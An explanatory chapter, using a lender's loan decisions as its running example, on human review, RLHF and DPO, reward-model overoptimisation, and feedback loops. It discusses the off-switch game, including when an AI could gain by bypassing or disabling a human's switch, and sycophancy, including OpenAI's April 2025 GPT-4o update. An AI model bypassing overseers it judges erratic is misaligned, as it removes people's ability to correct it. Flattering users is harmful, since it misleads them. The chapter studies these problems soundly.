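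Suppose such a rule applied to all 3,000 of the lender's refusals. If each review took 18 minutes, the experts would have time for only 200 uncertain approvals at half an hour each. Many of the refusals would be obvious, and under the deferral rule the experts would have spent that time on other cases. Reviewing every refusal may still be worthwhile, because a refused applicant gets a human decision even when the model is confidently wrong about her.

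As a compromise based on the MASAI design, the lender could give every refusal ten minutes with one reviewer, which takes 500 hours, and use the other 500 hours to have a second reviewer spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 refusals where that would help most. Giving most cases only one reviewer isn't always allowed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists for each mammogram. Clinics in these programmes can add the model as a third reader but can't use it to replace the second radiologist.

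The compromise also depends on the ten-minute reviewers examining their cases carefully. If they assume a colleague will catch anything difficult, they may approve without scrutiny the 2,000 refusals that nobody else reads.

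## How human feedback brings a system closer to human preferences

Dividing cases between a model and an expert makes sense only if some decisions are right and others wrong. The wording of a refusal letter often has no right answer. To learn which wording people prefer, the lender has to ask them. It can then use their answers to adjust the system that writes the letters.

### Aims that are hard to write as rules

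Developers have to define a goal precisely before a system can pursue it, and they can easily get the definition wrong. Shen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that may never turn at a busy junction because its developers defined safe driving as always giving way.

The lender could have the same problem with its letters. Suppose it wants them to be considerate and writes three rules: express regret, keep every sentence under 20 words, and name one thing the applicant could change. A draft could follow all three and still advise a recent widow to apply again with her husband's income. Nobody foresaw that case, but anyone who reads the draft will notice what is wrong with it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the importance of human feedback in AI to the fact that people can often recognise a good output in a complex task, even though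 it is extremely hard to write a formula for quality.

Even a complete list of criteria does not determine how much each one matters. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with plans for repairing damage an AI agent has done on a computer. An AI judge and human annotators can use the same criteria, but people may weight them differently depending on the situation. A model trained on the annotators' choices can learn those weightings without anyone writing them down.

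People's preferences also change, and new feedback can update the system to match, although old feedback slows the change. Suppose the lender has 3,000 old comparisons in which raters chose the formal letter 70% of the time, and adds 1,000 new ones in which they chose it 30% of the time. In the pooled data, raters still chose the formal letter 60% of the time. To match current preferences, the lender would have to drop the old comparisons or give them less weight.

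A rule is still better than feedback when it can express what the lender wants, because an applicant's lawyer can read and challenge a rule but can't read a preference that a model has learned from thousands of choices. The lender should therefore keep its age limit as a rule and use feedback for matters like tone.

### What each form of feedback tells the system

Raters can respond to a draft letter in several ways, which differ in what they convey and how much work they take.

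| Form | What the rater does | What the system can learn | Cost to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives a draft 3 out of 5 | How good one draft is, on her own scale | Reads one draft, but must keep her scale steady |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | Which is better, but not why or by how much | Reads two drafts |
| Edit | Rewrites the second sentence | What was wrong, and a better version | Several minutes and some skill |
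| Demonstration | Writes a whole letter | What a good letter looks like from start to finish | The most time and skill |
| Intervention | Stops a letter before it goes out | That sending it would be worse than not sending it | Little per stop, but she has to keep watching |
| Written comment | Writes "never suggest a partner's income to a widow" | A reason that may apply to many letters | A minute or so |

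*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison offers only two options, so it conveys at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. A five-point rating can convey up to 2.3 bits, although some of that is lost if one rater's 3 means the same as another's 4. Someone who writes a letter chooses from all the letters she could have written, so she reveals much more.

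In simulations on eight small grid worlds, that paper found demonstrations most useful early on, when the system knew little about what people wanted, and comparisons more useful later, for fine adjustments. This order doesn't always hold. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a simple environment in which a few settings determine which of the two is more informative.

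The effort of collecting feedback can matter more than how much information each item provides. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write and a comparison takes one minute, an hour of a rater's time produces three demonstrations or 60 comparisons. Many people can also tell which of two letters is better without being able to write either. Demonstrations generally need a purpose-built interface, according to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents a tool for collecting different kinds of feedback. A text box is enough for writing letters, but demonstrating how to steer a robot requires controls.

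Edits and comments can explain a problem that a low rating only signals. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes corrections as instructive because they show what went wrong and how to fix it. An edit also gives the lender a comparison without extra work from the rater, who presumably prefers her own version to the original. A comment is harder to use because a person or program has to turn it into a training signal. *RLHF-Blender* suggests treating it as a constraint, so that drafts with the feature it mentions must score higher or lower.

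### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons are among the most common forms of feedback. The usual way of learning from them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a procedure that starts with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. At the lender, it would continue as follows:

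1. Give the system the facts of a refusal and have it write two letters.
2. Ask a rater which letter she prefers, and repeat this for thousands of refusals.
3. Train a reward model, which reads a letter and gives it a score, to predict the raters' choices.
4. Adjust the letter-writing system so that its letters get higher scores.

Step 3 needs a link between scores and choices. Developers often use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of letters A and B, then:

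P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Suppose letter A tells the applicant what she could change, letter B doesn't, and raters prefer A 75% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.75 gives exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) = 1/3, so the difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference is meaningful, so scores of 1.1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101.1 and 100.

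Training finds this difference by penalising the reward model for choices it considered unlikely. For each comparison, the penalty is:

loss = −log P(the rater's choice)

If the reward model gave the two letters equal scores, its average loss would be 0.69. Scoring A higher by 1.1 lowers the loss to 0.56, the minimum possible when raters split 75 to 25. Scoring A higher by 3 would raise the loss to 0.80, because the model would give B a very low probability and incur a large loss each time a rater chose it.

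The lender won't have a hundred judgments on every pair, so its reward model has to generalise, and the formula then makes strong predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.2 higher than C's and A should beat C 90% of the time. Real raters may not behave like this. They might prefer A to B for its advice, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can represent these circular preferences, and if all three majorities were equally large, the best fit would give the letters equal scores.

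### Adjusting the system without moving it too far

In step 4, the system writes letters, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring letters more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting system

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and β sets how strongly that change is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the system might produce a single high-scoring answer instead of varied ones.

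The objective has an exact solution. The best system multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the lender's system initially writes letters A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's.

| β | Share of letters that are A after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.99% |

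With β at 1, the system writes letter A as often as raters preferred it. With a weaker penalty, almost every applicant gets A, although raters chose B a quarter of the time. A developer who sets β is therefore partly deciding how far the majority's preference should prevail, though they may think of it only as a technical setting.

### Direct preference optimisation

The full procedure is complicated and often unstable. The developer has to train a separate reward model, then keep generating and scoring new answers while adjusting the system. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, skips both steps.

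They start from the exact solution above. If the best system follows from the rewards, one can also work backwards from the system to the rewards:

reward of an answer = β × log(its probability now / its probability at the start) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The developer can put the remaining terms straight into the loss:

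loss = −log σ(β × log(preferred now / preferred at start) − β × log(rejected now / rejected at start))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. For the lender's two letters with β at 0.5, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% and lowering that of B from 50% to 10% gives an implied difference of 0.5 × (ln 1.8 − ln 0.2), which is again ln 3. The system has learned the raters' preference without a separate model to score letters.

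Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of each preferred answer and lowers that of each rejected one. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the system currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogues. They tested models of up to six billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

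*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that DPO is simple and stable. But DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and uses the same human choices as RLHF, so raters' consistent mistakes will affect both methods. The standard version also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If training leads the lender's system to write a new kind of letter, the data will include no comparisons of such letters until the lender collects more feedback.

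### The off-switch game

A system can learn from human intervention only if it lets people intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

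Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which is true and stops the action only if it is bad.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

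Waiting is worth four points more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot useful information. If the robot were already certain that the action was worth +10, waiting and acting would be equally good, and it would gain nothing by keeping its off switch.

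Real people make mistakes, and these can reverse the result. Suppose the robot is right 95% of the time, like the lender's model, and the human is one of the lender's original reviewers, who stops 40% of bad actions and 2% of good ones. Acting at once is worth 9 points on average and waiting is worth 9.01. Waiting is better under the same condition that decides whether review lowers the lender's error rate, and this reviewer barely meets it. If she were slightly worse, the robot would have a reason to bypass her, even though its only objective is to do what is good for people.

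Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of error, in which the human makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If an action is worth U, she allows it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/t)), where a larger t means a more erratic human. This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with "go ahead" and "stop" as the two options. When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

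σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot has more reason to wait for a human when it is uncertain and the human is responsive. It has less reason to wait when it has a strong view and the human often overrules it. One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

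### What the game assumes

The robot's goal must be the human's good, because a robot that pursued her approval could score well by misleading her about the action. It must also treat her decision as evidence about what she wants. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would never gain by waiting for her decision. She must also understand the proposal well enough to choose sensibly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the similar point that a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows that she is irrational, has less incentive to defer to her.

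The game consists of a single decision, waiting carries no penalty, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of robot beliefs and human irrationality. It finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice, and describes the bell curve and error formula in the original analysis as typically unrealistic.

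Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot with no information about what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

A language model trained with a reward model probably also lacks the kind of uncertainty the game requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if that reward were the average of all the possibilities. A fixed reward model gives each letter one score, so the training described above does not by itself give a system the reason to accept correction that the agent has in the game. The result is best read as a guide to what a designer would have to build.

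### Raters who disagree or cannot judge

A 75% preference for letter A could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that three-quarters of raters always want A and the rest always want B. The reward difference is 1.1 in both cases. If there are two camps, the lender would do better to offer two kinds of letter, but it can't tell from the pooled score whether the camps exist. To find out, it would need to record who made each choice and give some pairs to several raters.

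Developers may not be checking whether human feedback is reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most assumed the feedback was reliable and did not report how much raters agreed. Even reliable feedback does not settle whose preferences should count, a question that *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts first among the problems with RLHF.

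Raters may also agree because they share a blind spot. A rater can judge within a minute whether a letter is polite, but she has to check the bank statements to judge whether its explanation of the refusal is true. If she doesn't check them, she will prefer a fluent false explanation to a clumsy true one. Checking gets harder as the output gets longer and more complex. Shen and colleagues call for methods that help people check the output of large language models while using them, because such open-ended systems are hard to test in advance.

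Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. With 100 comparisons of the fluent and the clumsy letter, the lender's estimate of how often raters prefer the fluent one could be off by ten percentage points. With 10,000, the estimate would be within about one point, but raters would still prefer the fluent letter even though it is false.

### Pushing a reward model too far

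A reward model can also give high scores to letters that no rater would like, and generating more drafts makes the lender more likely to send one. Suppose the model scores one draft in 1,000 far too high, perhaps because raters liked a sentence of regret and it therefore gives its highest scores to letters containing nothing else. If the lender generates ten drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, it will send one of these letters about 1% of the time. If it generates 1,000 drafts, it will do so about 63% of the time, even though the reward model is the same.

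Training towards higher reward is also a search for high-scoring drafts, and it can find ones that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore penalise the system for moving away from its starting version. The penalty makes overrated drafts less likely but doesn't correct their scores, so someone at the lender has to read the highest-scoring letters from time to time, have raters compare them with ordinary ones, and retrain the reward model on the results.

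How serious this is depends on the kind of error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models with reinforcement learning is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for random errors, because they favour no particular behaviour and partly cancel out. It would be less reassuring for a reward model that consistently scores expressions of regret too highly, since every round of training would push the letters towards more regret.

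### Flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to please or agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate, is a consistent error of this kind. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants across varied writing tasks. They also found that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

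*Semantic Reward Collapse* suggests that training mixes up different reasons for disliking an answer. An applicant might give a letter a thumbs-down because it misstates her income or because it correctly says her debts are too high. The system receives the same negative signal in both cases. The paper offers this as a possible explanation and doesn't claim to have established it.

Training can turn a slight bias in raters' feedback into a large change in behaviour. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer a reply that agrees with an applicant's mistaken complaint to one that corrects it. The rewards for the two replies then differ by only 0.2. If the system starts out writing both replies equally often and β is 0.1, it will end up agreeing with the complaint 88% of the time.

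It is harder to show that this happens in real systems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy can grow stronger after preference training, but describes the evidence as mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the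 model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can click as soon as they have read an answer, which may be days before they find out whether the advice was good.

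This account doesn't establish that the clicks caused the problem. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. The company has information that outsiders lack, but it has an interest in how people see the episode.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and so did those of a trial with a small number of users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the training, and a test that uses the same signal as the training is likely to miss whatever that signal misses. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

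OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The testers had no metric to support their doubts, but they had used the model at length and could judge it as a whole, whereas a user's click records a judgment of only one answer.

### Human feedback in 2026

People now supply only part of the feedback that developers use in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater in choosing between two answers. In Constitutional AI, an influential version of this method, the model judges answers using principles that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives cost as the main reason for the switch. It also warns that a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort what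 the system learns, and says that many developers keep some human supervision for this reason.

The lender could have an AI judge compare 50,000 pairs of letters, then have people re-judge 500 of those pairs, chosen at random. If the people agreed with the AI on 90% of the sample, the agreement rate across all 50,000 pairs would probably be between 87% and 93%. But the sample might include only two or three letters to bereaved applicants, so the lender would have to check more of those separately.

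In mathematics and programming, developers often need no judge because software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. At the lender, a program could check that the loan amount in the letter matches the file. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that developers who use an automatic check must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

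For open-ended work, many developers now use rubrics, a return to written rules in which an AI judge interprets a list of explicit criteria and applies them one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks that can't be checked automatically, and cites work in which training with rubrics produced better instruction-following than training with preference-based reward models. It adds that comparisons of the two in expert fields have been limited because researchers lacked data from the same experts giving both kinds of feedback on the same tasks. Developers also combine the two, for example by deriving rubrics from people's comparisons of outputs.

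The companies' own documents confirm that people still give feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the later stages of training, the company aims to bring its models in line with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and says that the company may train on conversations that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons.

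OpenAI gives less detail about raters. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, says that reasoning models learn to refine their thinking and recognise mistakes through reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention human raters. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and that experienced professionals created examples of real office work. Those examples may include demonstrations, the form of feedback that takes a person the most time. OpenAI also used data generated by its earlier models.

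Neither company's public summary gives the number of human judgments or compares their influence with that of AI judges and automatic checks. Anthropic's doesn't specify whether people or models produced its preference data. These documents therefore don't show whether human feedback now shapes most of a model's behaviour or mainly corrects the other signals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* argues that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and criticizes them for disclosing little about how they use it.

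## What happens when one reviewer does all three jobs

A lender that retrains its model on its reviewers' decisions is using those decisions as feedback, whether or not the reviewers know it. With a single click, a reviewer may then be applying the law, using her own knowledge and training the next model, though these jobs sometimes call for different decisions.

### Three conflicts, each in a loan

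The law generally requires a lender to treat like cases alike, but expertise often involves knowing when to make an exception. In *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German banks by the Berlin research institute HIIG, a customer adviser recalls assuming that parents on parental leave couldn't get a mortgage. Then a caseworker told him to process the application manually. If one couple gets a mortgage this way, another with the same income and savings could be refused because their adviser doesn't know about the manual route.

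Here the law should determine whether an exception is allowed, and the expert should decide whether this couple qualifies. If the lender must have proof that borrowers can afford the loan, an officer's confidence in a family cannot replace it, though she may know which proof to ask for, such as an employer's letter giving the date a borrower will return to work. If the exception is lawful, the lender should write it down so that the second couple gets it too.

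Preferences can conflict with the law more directly. Suppose the lender shows its officers pairs of equally sound applications, asks which borrower they would prefer, and trains its model on the answers. Gaudeul and colleagues asked their 1,411 professionals about their preferences before the experiment, and 60% favoured German applicants. A model trained on such answers could learn the same preference. The law should prevail outright, because an officer has no authority to waive an applicant's right to equal treatment. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act, the law also takes precedence over the provider's own statistical measure of fairness, which doesn't bind the reviewer.

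Expertise and preference can conflict even when every option is lawful. The plumber wants to borrow €15,000 at 6% interest. Over three years she would pay €456 a month, and over five years €290 a month, but the longer loan costs nearly €1,000 more in interest. The officer thinks three years is wiser, but the plumber prefers five because her income is irregular. Her preference should prevail, since she has to pay the interest and manage the monthly payments. But if the officer knows that the road outside the workshop will close next year, she should say so before the plumber chooses, and may have to reconsider whether the lender should offer the loan at all.

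A reviewer could handle all three cases well and still leave a log that shows only "override, approve" for each.

### The policy-maker and the reviewer

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, by Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, models this problem as one between two people. A strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm to meet goals such as accuracy and equal treatment of groups. A practical decision-maker reviews its recommendations and makes the final decisions. At the lender, these could be a senior manager and a loan officer.

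They first observe that if reviewers can change any decision, the manager has no control over which goals the system achieves. They also observe that even if reviewers may change only a small share of decisions, a manager who ignores the reviewers can choose the wrong algorithm.

Suppose the lender's reviewers may change at most 2% of decisions, or 200 a month. Model A makes 500 errors a month, none of which a reviewer could spot from the file. Model B makes 600, but many come from misreading bank statements, which a reviewer can catch. If reviewers correct 200 of B's errors, 400 remain, so the less accurate model leaves fewer errors after review.

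The manager rarely knows in advance what reviewers will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest a cautious rule, which is to work out the worst result that reviewers could produce with each algorithm and choose the algorithm whose worst result is best:

chosen algorithm = arg max over algorithms of (min over possible reviewer behaviour of the goals achieved)

| Errors per month | Model A | Model B | Model B with restricted overrides |
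|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Most helpful reviewers | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Most harmful reviewers | 700 | 800 | 650 |

If reviewers can use the 200 changes without restriction, a manager following the rule picks A, because the worst reviewers could reverse 200 correct decisions under either model. The manager would have made the same choice by ignoring reviewers altogether. The rule is more useful if the lender can limit the damage. In the last column, an override takes effect only after software confirms that a figure was misread, so reviewers can make at most 50 harmful changes and the manager picks B. A lender that has measured its reviewers' detection and false-override rates could also use those rates instead of assuming the worst.

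### Five changed decisions

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested how much a few changes matter on the Boston housing dataset, a standard benchmark with 506 records. Their classifier predicted whether house prices in an area were above the median, and was penalized if its predictions varied with the share of Black residents or with the property tax rate. The sizes of the two penalties, 0.5 and 0.25, represented the policy-maker's values.

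The researchers then found that a wide range of other penalty sizes would have changed no more than 1% of the decisions, or about five of the 506. A reviewer who changed those five decisions could therefore produce the results of a policy that weighted the two goals quite differently.

If very different weights lead to the same decision in 99% of cases, the choice of weights may not matter much, at least for these data. But at the lender, the other 1% is 100 applicants a month, and they could all belong to one group.

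In another test, the researchers changed randomly chosen recommendations to match the recorded outcomes. The more recommendations they corrected, the worse the results became for the two sensitive traits. They attribute this to bias in the dataset. A reviewer who makes each decision more accurate can therefore move the whole system away from the policy-maker's goals.

They also divided the cases between two local reviewers, who each pursued the policy-maker's goals within their own group. This did better than a single policy for everyone on one sensitive trait and worse on the other. The differences were small relative to their margins of error, and accuracy was between 45% and 55% on a task where guessing would be right about half the time. Classifiers and fixed rules stood in for human reviewers in all of these tests. The tests therefore illustrate how reviewers could change a policy but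 don't measure how often they do.

Suppose a lender's northern branch approves 80% of its applicants and its southern branch 40%, and each approves men and women at the same rate. If 900 men and 100 women apply in the north, and 100 men and 900 women in the south, the lender approves 76% of the men and 44% of the women. Local reviewers can't see this gap in their own branch's files, so someone has to monitor the combined results.

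### Whose preferences a correction expresses

Suppose an officer overrides a refusal and approves the plumber's loan. She may believe management wants more lending to small firms, she may favour tradespeople herself, or the plumber may have explained how much the workshop matters. The correction could reflect the preferences of the policy-maker, the reviewer or the applicant.

The evidence suggests that overrides mostly reflect the preferences of the reviewer and the company. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals' choices reflected their own stated preferences just as strongly with an AI system as without one. The professionals who were interviewed also tended to put their company first. Applicants had no say in the experiment, and at most lenders, their wishes would affect a decision only if the officer asked about them. The lender therefore shouldn't treat overrides as evidence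 of what applicants want.

A lender could try to work out an officer's preferences from her past decisions. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) shows mathematically that this is often possible, and that an algorithm could then steer her decisions. In the paper's example, a loan manager treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit displays 94% instead, and he responds as if it were 80%, the actual chance.

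Their main model assumes that the manager has no information the algorithm lacks, which removes much of the reason for employing an expert. If he doubts a score because he knows about a factory closure, inflating the score would cancel out useful knowledge. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that he be able to interpret the output correctly, which he can't do if the figures he sees are false. And if he discovers the manipulation, the algorithm can no longer steer him as precisely, because in the model's equilibrium it can give him only a rough range. The lender would do better to show him how his decisions differ from its policy and ask why.

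### When review decisions become training data

On the earlier figures, the lender's reviewers override 390 recommendations a month, and 200 of those overrides are right and 190 are wrong. They also accept 300 wrong recommendations, which the log records as approved by a human. If the lender stores every final decision as the correct answer, 490 of its 10,000 answers are wrong.

These errors can also mislead the lender when it compares models.

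| Model | Real errors | Disagreements with the stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 500 | 390 |
| Exact copy of the reviewers' decisions | 490 | 0 |
| Perfect model | 0 | 490 |

The perfect model ranks last on this test. Training only on the overrides would be worse, because almost half of them are wrong.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses what happens when people make decisions with a model's help, the next model learns from those decisions, and the cycle repeats. If people improve on each model's output, the models get better until they reach a stable point, but if people make the output worse, each new model is worse than the last. An organisation that measures success only by agreement with its reviewers can't tell whether its models are getting better or worse.

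For the lender, suppose each new model copies the reviewers' final decisions perfectly, and the reviewers' detection rate d and false-override rate f stay the same. The error rate then stops changing at:

stable error rate = f/(d + f) = 0.02/(0.40 + 0.02) = 4.8%

A poor model that starts with 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases improves to 1,360 after one round of retraining, 989 after two, and eventually about 476. A model that starts with 100 errors gets worse, rising to 258, then 350, then 403, and eventually to the same 476. The reviewers' limits determine where both models end up. Real models won't copy decisions perfectly, and one that averages over many reviewers may cancel out some of their random errors, but not the mistakes they share.

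Sühr and colleagues measured part of this process in a study of 1,408 people and analyzed the results from 1,289 of them. Each participant solved ten puzzles, choosing the most valuable set of items that fit within a knapsack's weight limit. The researchers could calculate the best solution to each puzzle, so they knew how good every answer was. Some participants got no help, and others got suggestions from one of six models.

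| | Model's average score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People greatly improved on the weakest model's suggestions but barely changed the quality of the strongest model's. The researchers infer from this that repeated retraining would settle at a score of about 92%, where 100% is the best possible value. Participants sometimes submitted a worse answer than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. Performance bonuses had no detectable effect, though the researchers tested them only on people working without a model.

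The study supports the idea that people can improve a weak model. It can't show whether they would make a very good one worse, since no model scored above 92%. The researchers did not run successive rounds in which people worked with a model trained on earlier participants' answers. They trained all six models on optimal solutions and used separate groups of people to infer what would happen over successive rounds, so the long-run result is a projection.

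At least one system has learned people's prejudices from their decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how a British medical school in the 1980s used old admission files to develop a program for sorting applications. The selectors had been biased against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and the program reproduced the bias. A lender that trained a model on its reviewers' overrides could also reproduce their prejudices, while describing the model as corrected by humans.

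The AI Act partly addresses this risk. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), providers of high-risk systems must minimise biased feedback loops, particularly in systems that keep learning after launch.

### The loans nobody made

The lender could avoid relying on reviewers' opinions by waiting to see who repays, but it sees repayment only for the loans it grants. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

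An expert's private knowledge makes the problem worse. Suppose the incomes of 100 applicants fell during the flood, and 60 of them would repay a loan. The officer knows whose businesses have reopened and approves 50 applicants, of whom 45 repay. The data show that 90% of borrowers whose income fell repay, but don't record how she chose them. A model trained on these data could approve all 100 applicants, and 40 would default.

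Statistical methods offer only limited help here. When decision-makers use facts missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can estimate only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single estimate, researchers have to assume that the recorded data account for who was selected, and that similar people were sometimes selected and sometimes not. The officer's flood cases violate the first assumption.

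*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning they were in arrears for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. In a simulation by the same researchers, testing a model only on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of the loans it would approve would go bad, but the actual rate on new applicants was 21%.

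The researchers also compared ten ways of training a model on Monedo's data. Labeling every refused applicant as a bad borrower worked worst. Among the applicants that model rated safest, about 31% were bad borrowers, compared with 24% when the researchers left refused applicants out of the training data and 22% with their own method. A lender that stores each human refusal as proof that the applicant would have defaulted relies on the same assumption as the worst method.

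Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so these figures don't show how much reviewers contribute to the problem. In the simulations, the researchers replaced some of the model's decisions with manual ones based on a hidden trait, and the damage persisted no matter how many they replaced. They conclude that guessing the missing outcomes can improve a model only modestly. They saw more promise in accounting for refused applicants when testing a model. They estimate this could raise profit by about 8% when a lender uses the test results to decide how many applicants to accept.

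Another approach, proposed by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, is to use experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where the experts are consistent. In later simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a method of this kind performed best in every case except its failure mode. It is hard to know when that failure mode applies. The medical school's selectors may also have been consistent, and agreement among loan officers could reflect either shared knowledge or shared prejudice.

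### Ways to separate the jobs

German banks already separate some of the work. HIIG describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff advise customers but can't normally change a clear result. The lender could go further by giving legal questions to compliance staff, local questions to experienced officers, and questions of wording to raters. But each person would then see less of the whole. HIIG found that nobody in the banks' process had a complete overview, which made special cases harder to correct.

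If one person has to do several jobs, she can at least record which one led to her decision. A reason code is a short label that the reviewer picks from a list, and the lender can treat each kind of override differently:

- "Legal rule": a compliance officer checks it and, if possible, turns it into a rule in the software.
- "Fact missing from the data": the lender adds the fact to the application form, and keeps the case out of training until the model can see it.
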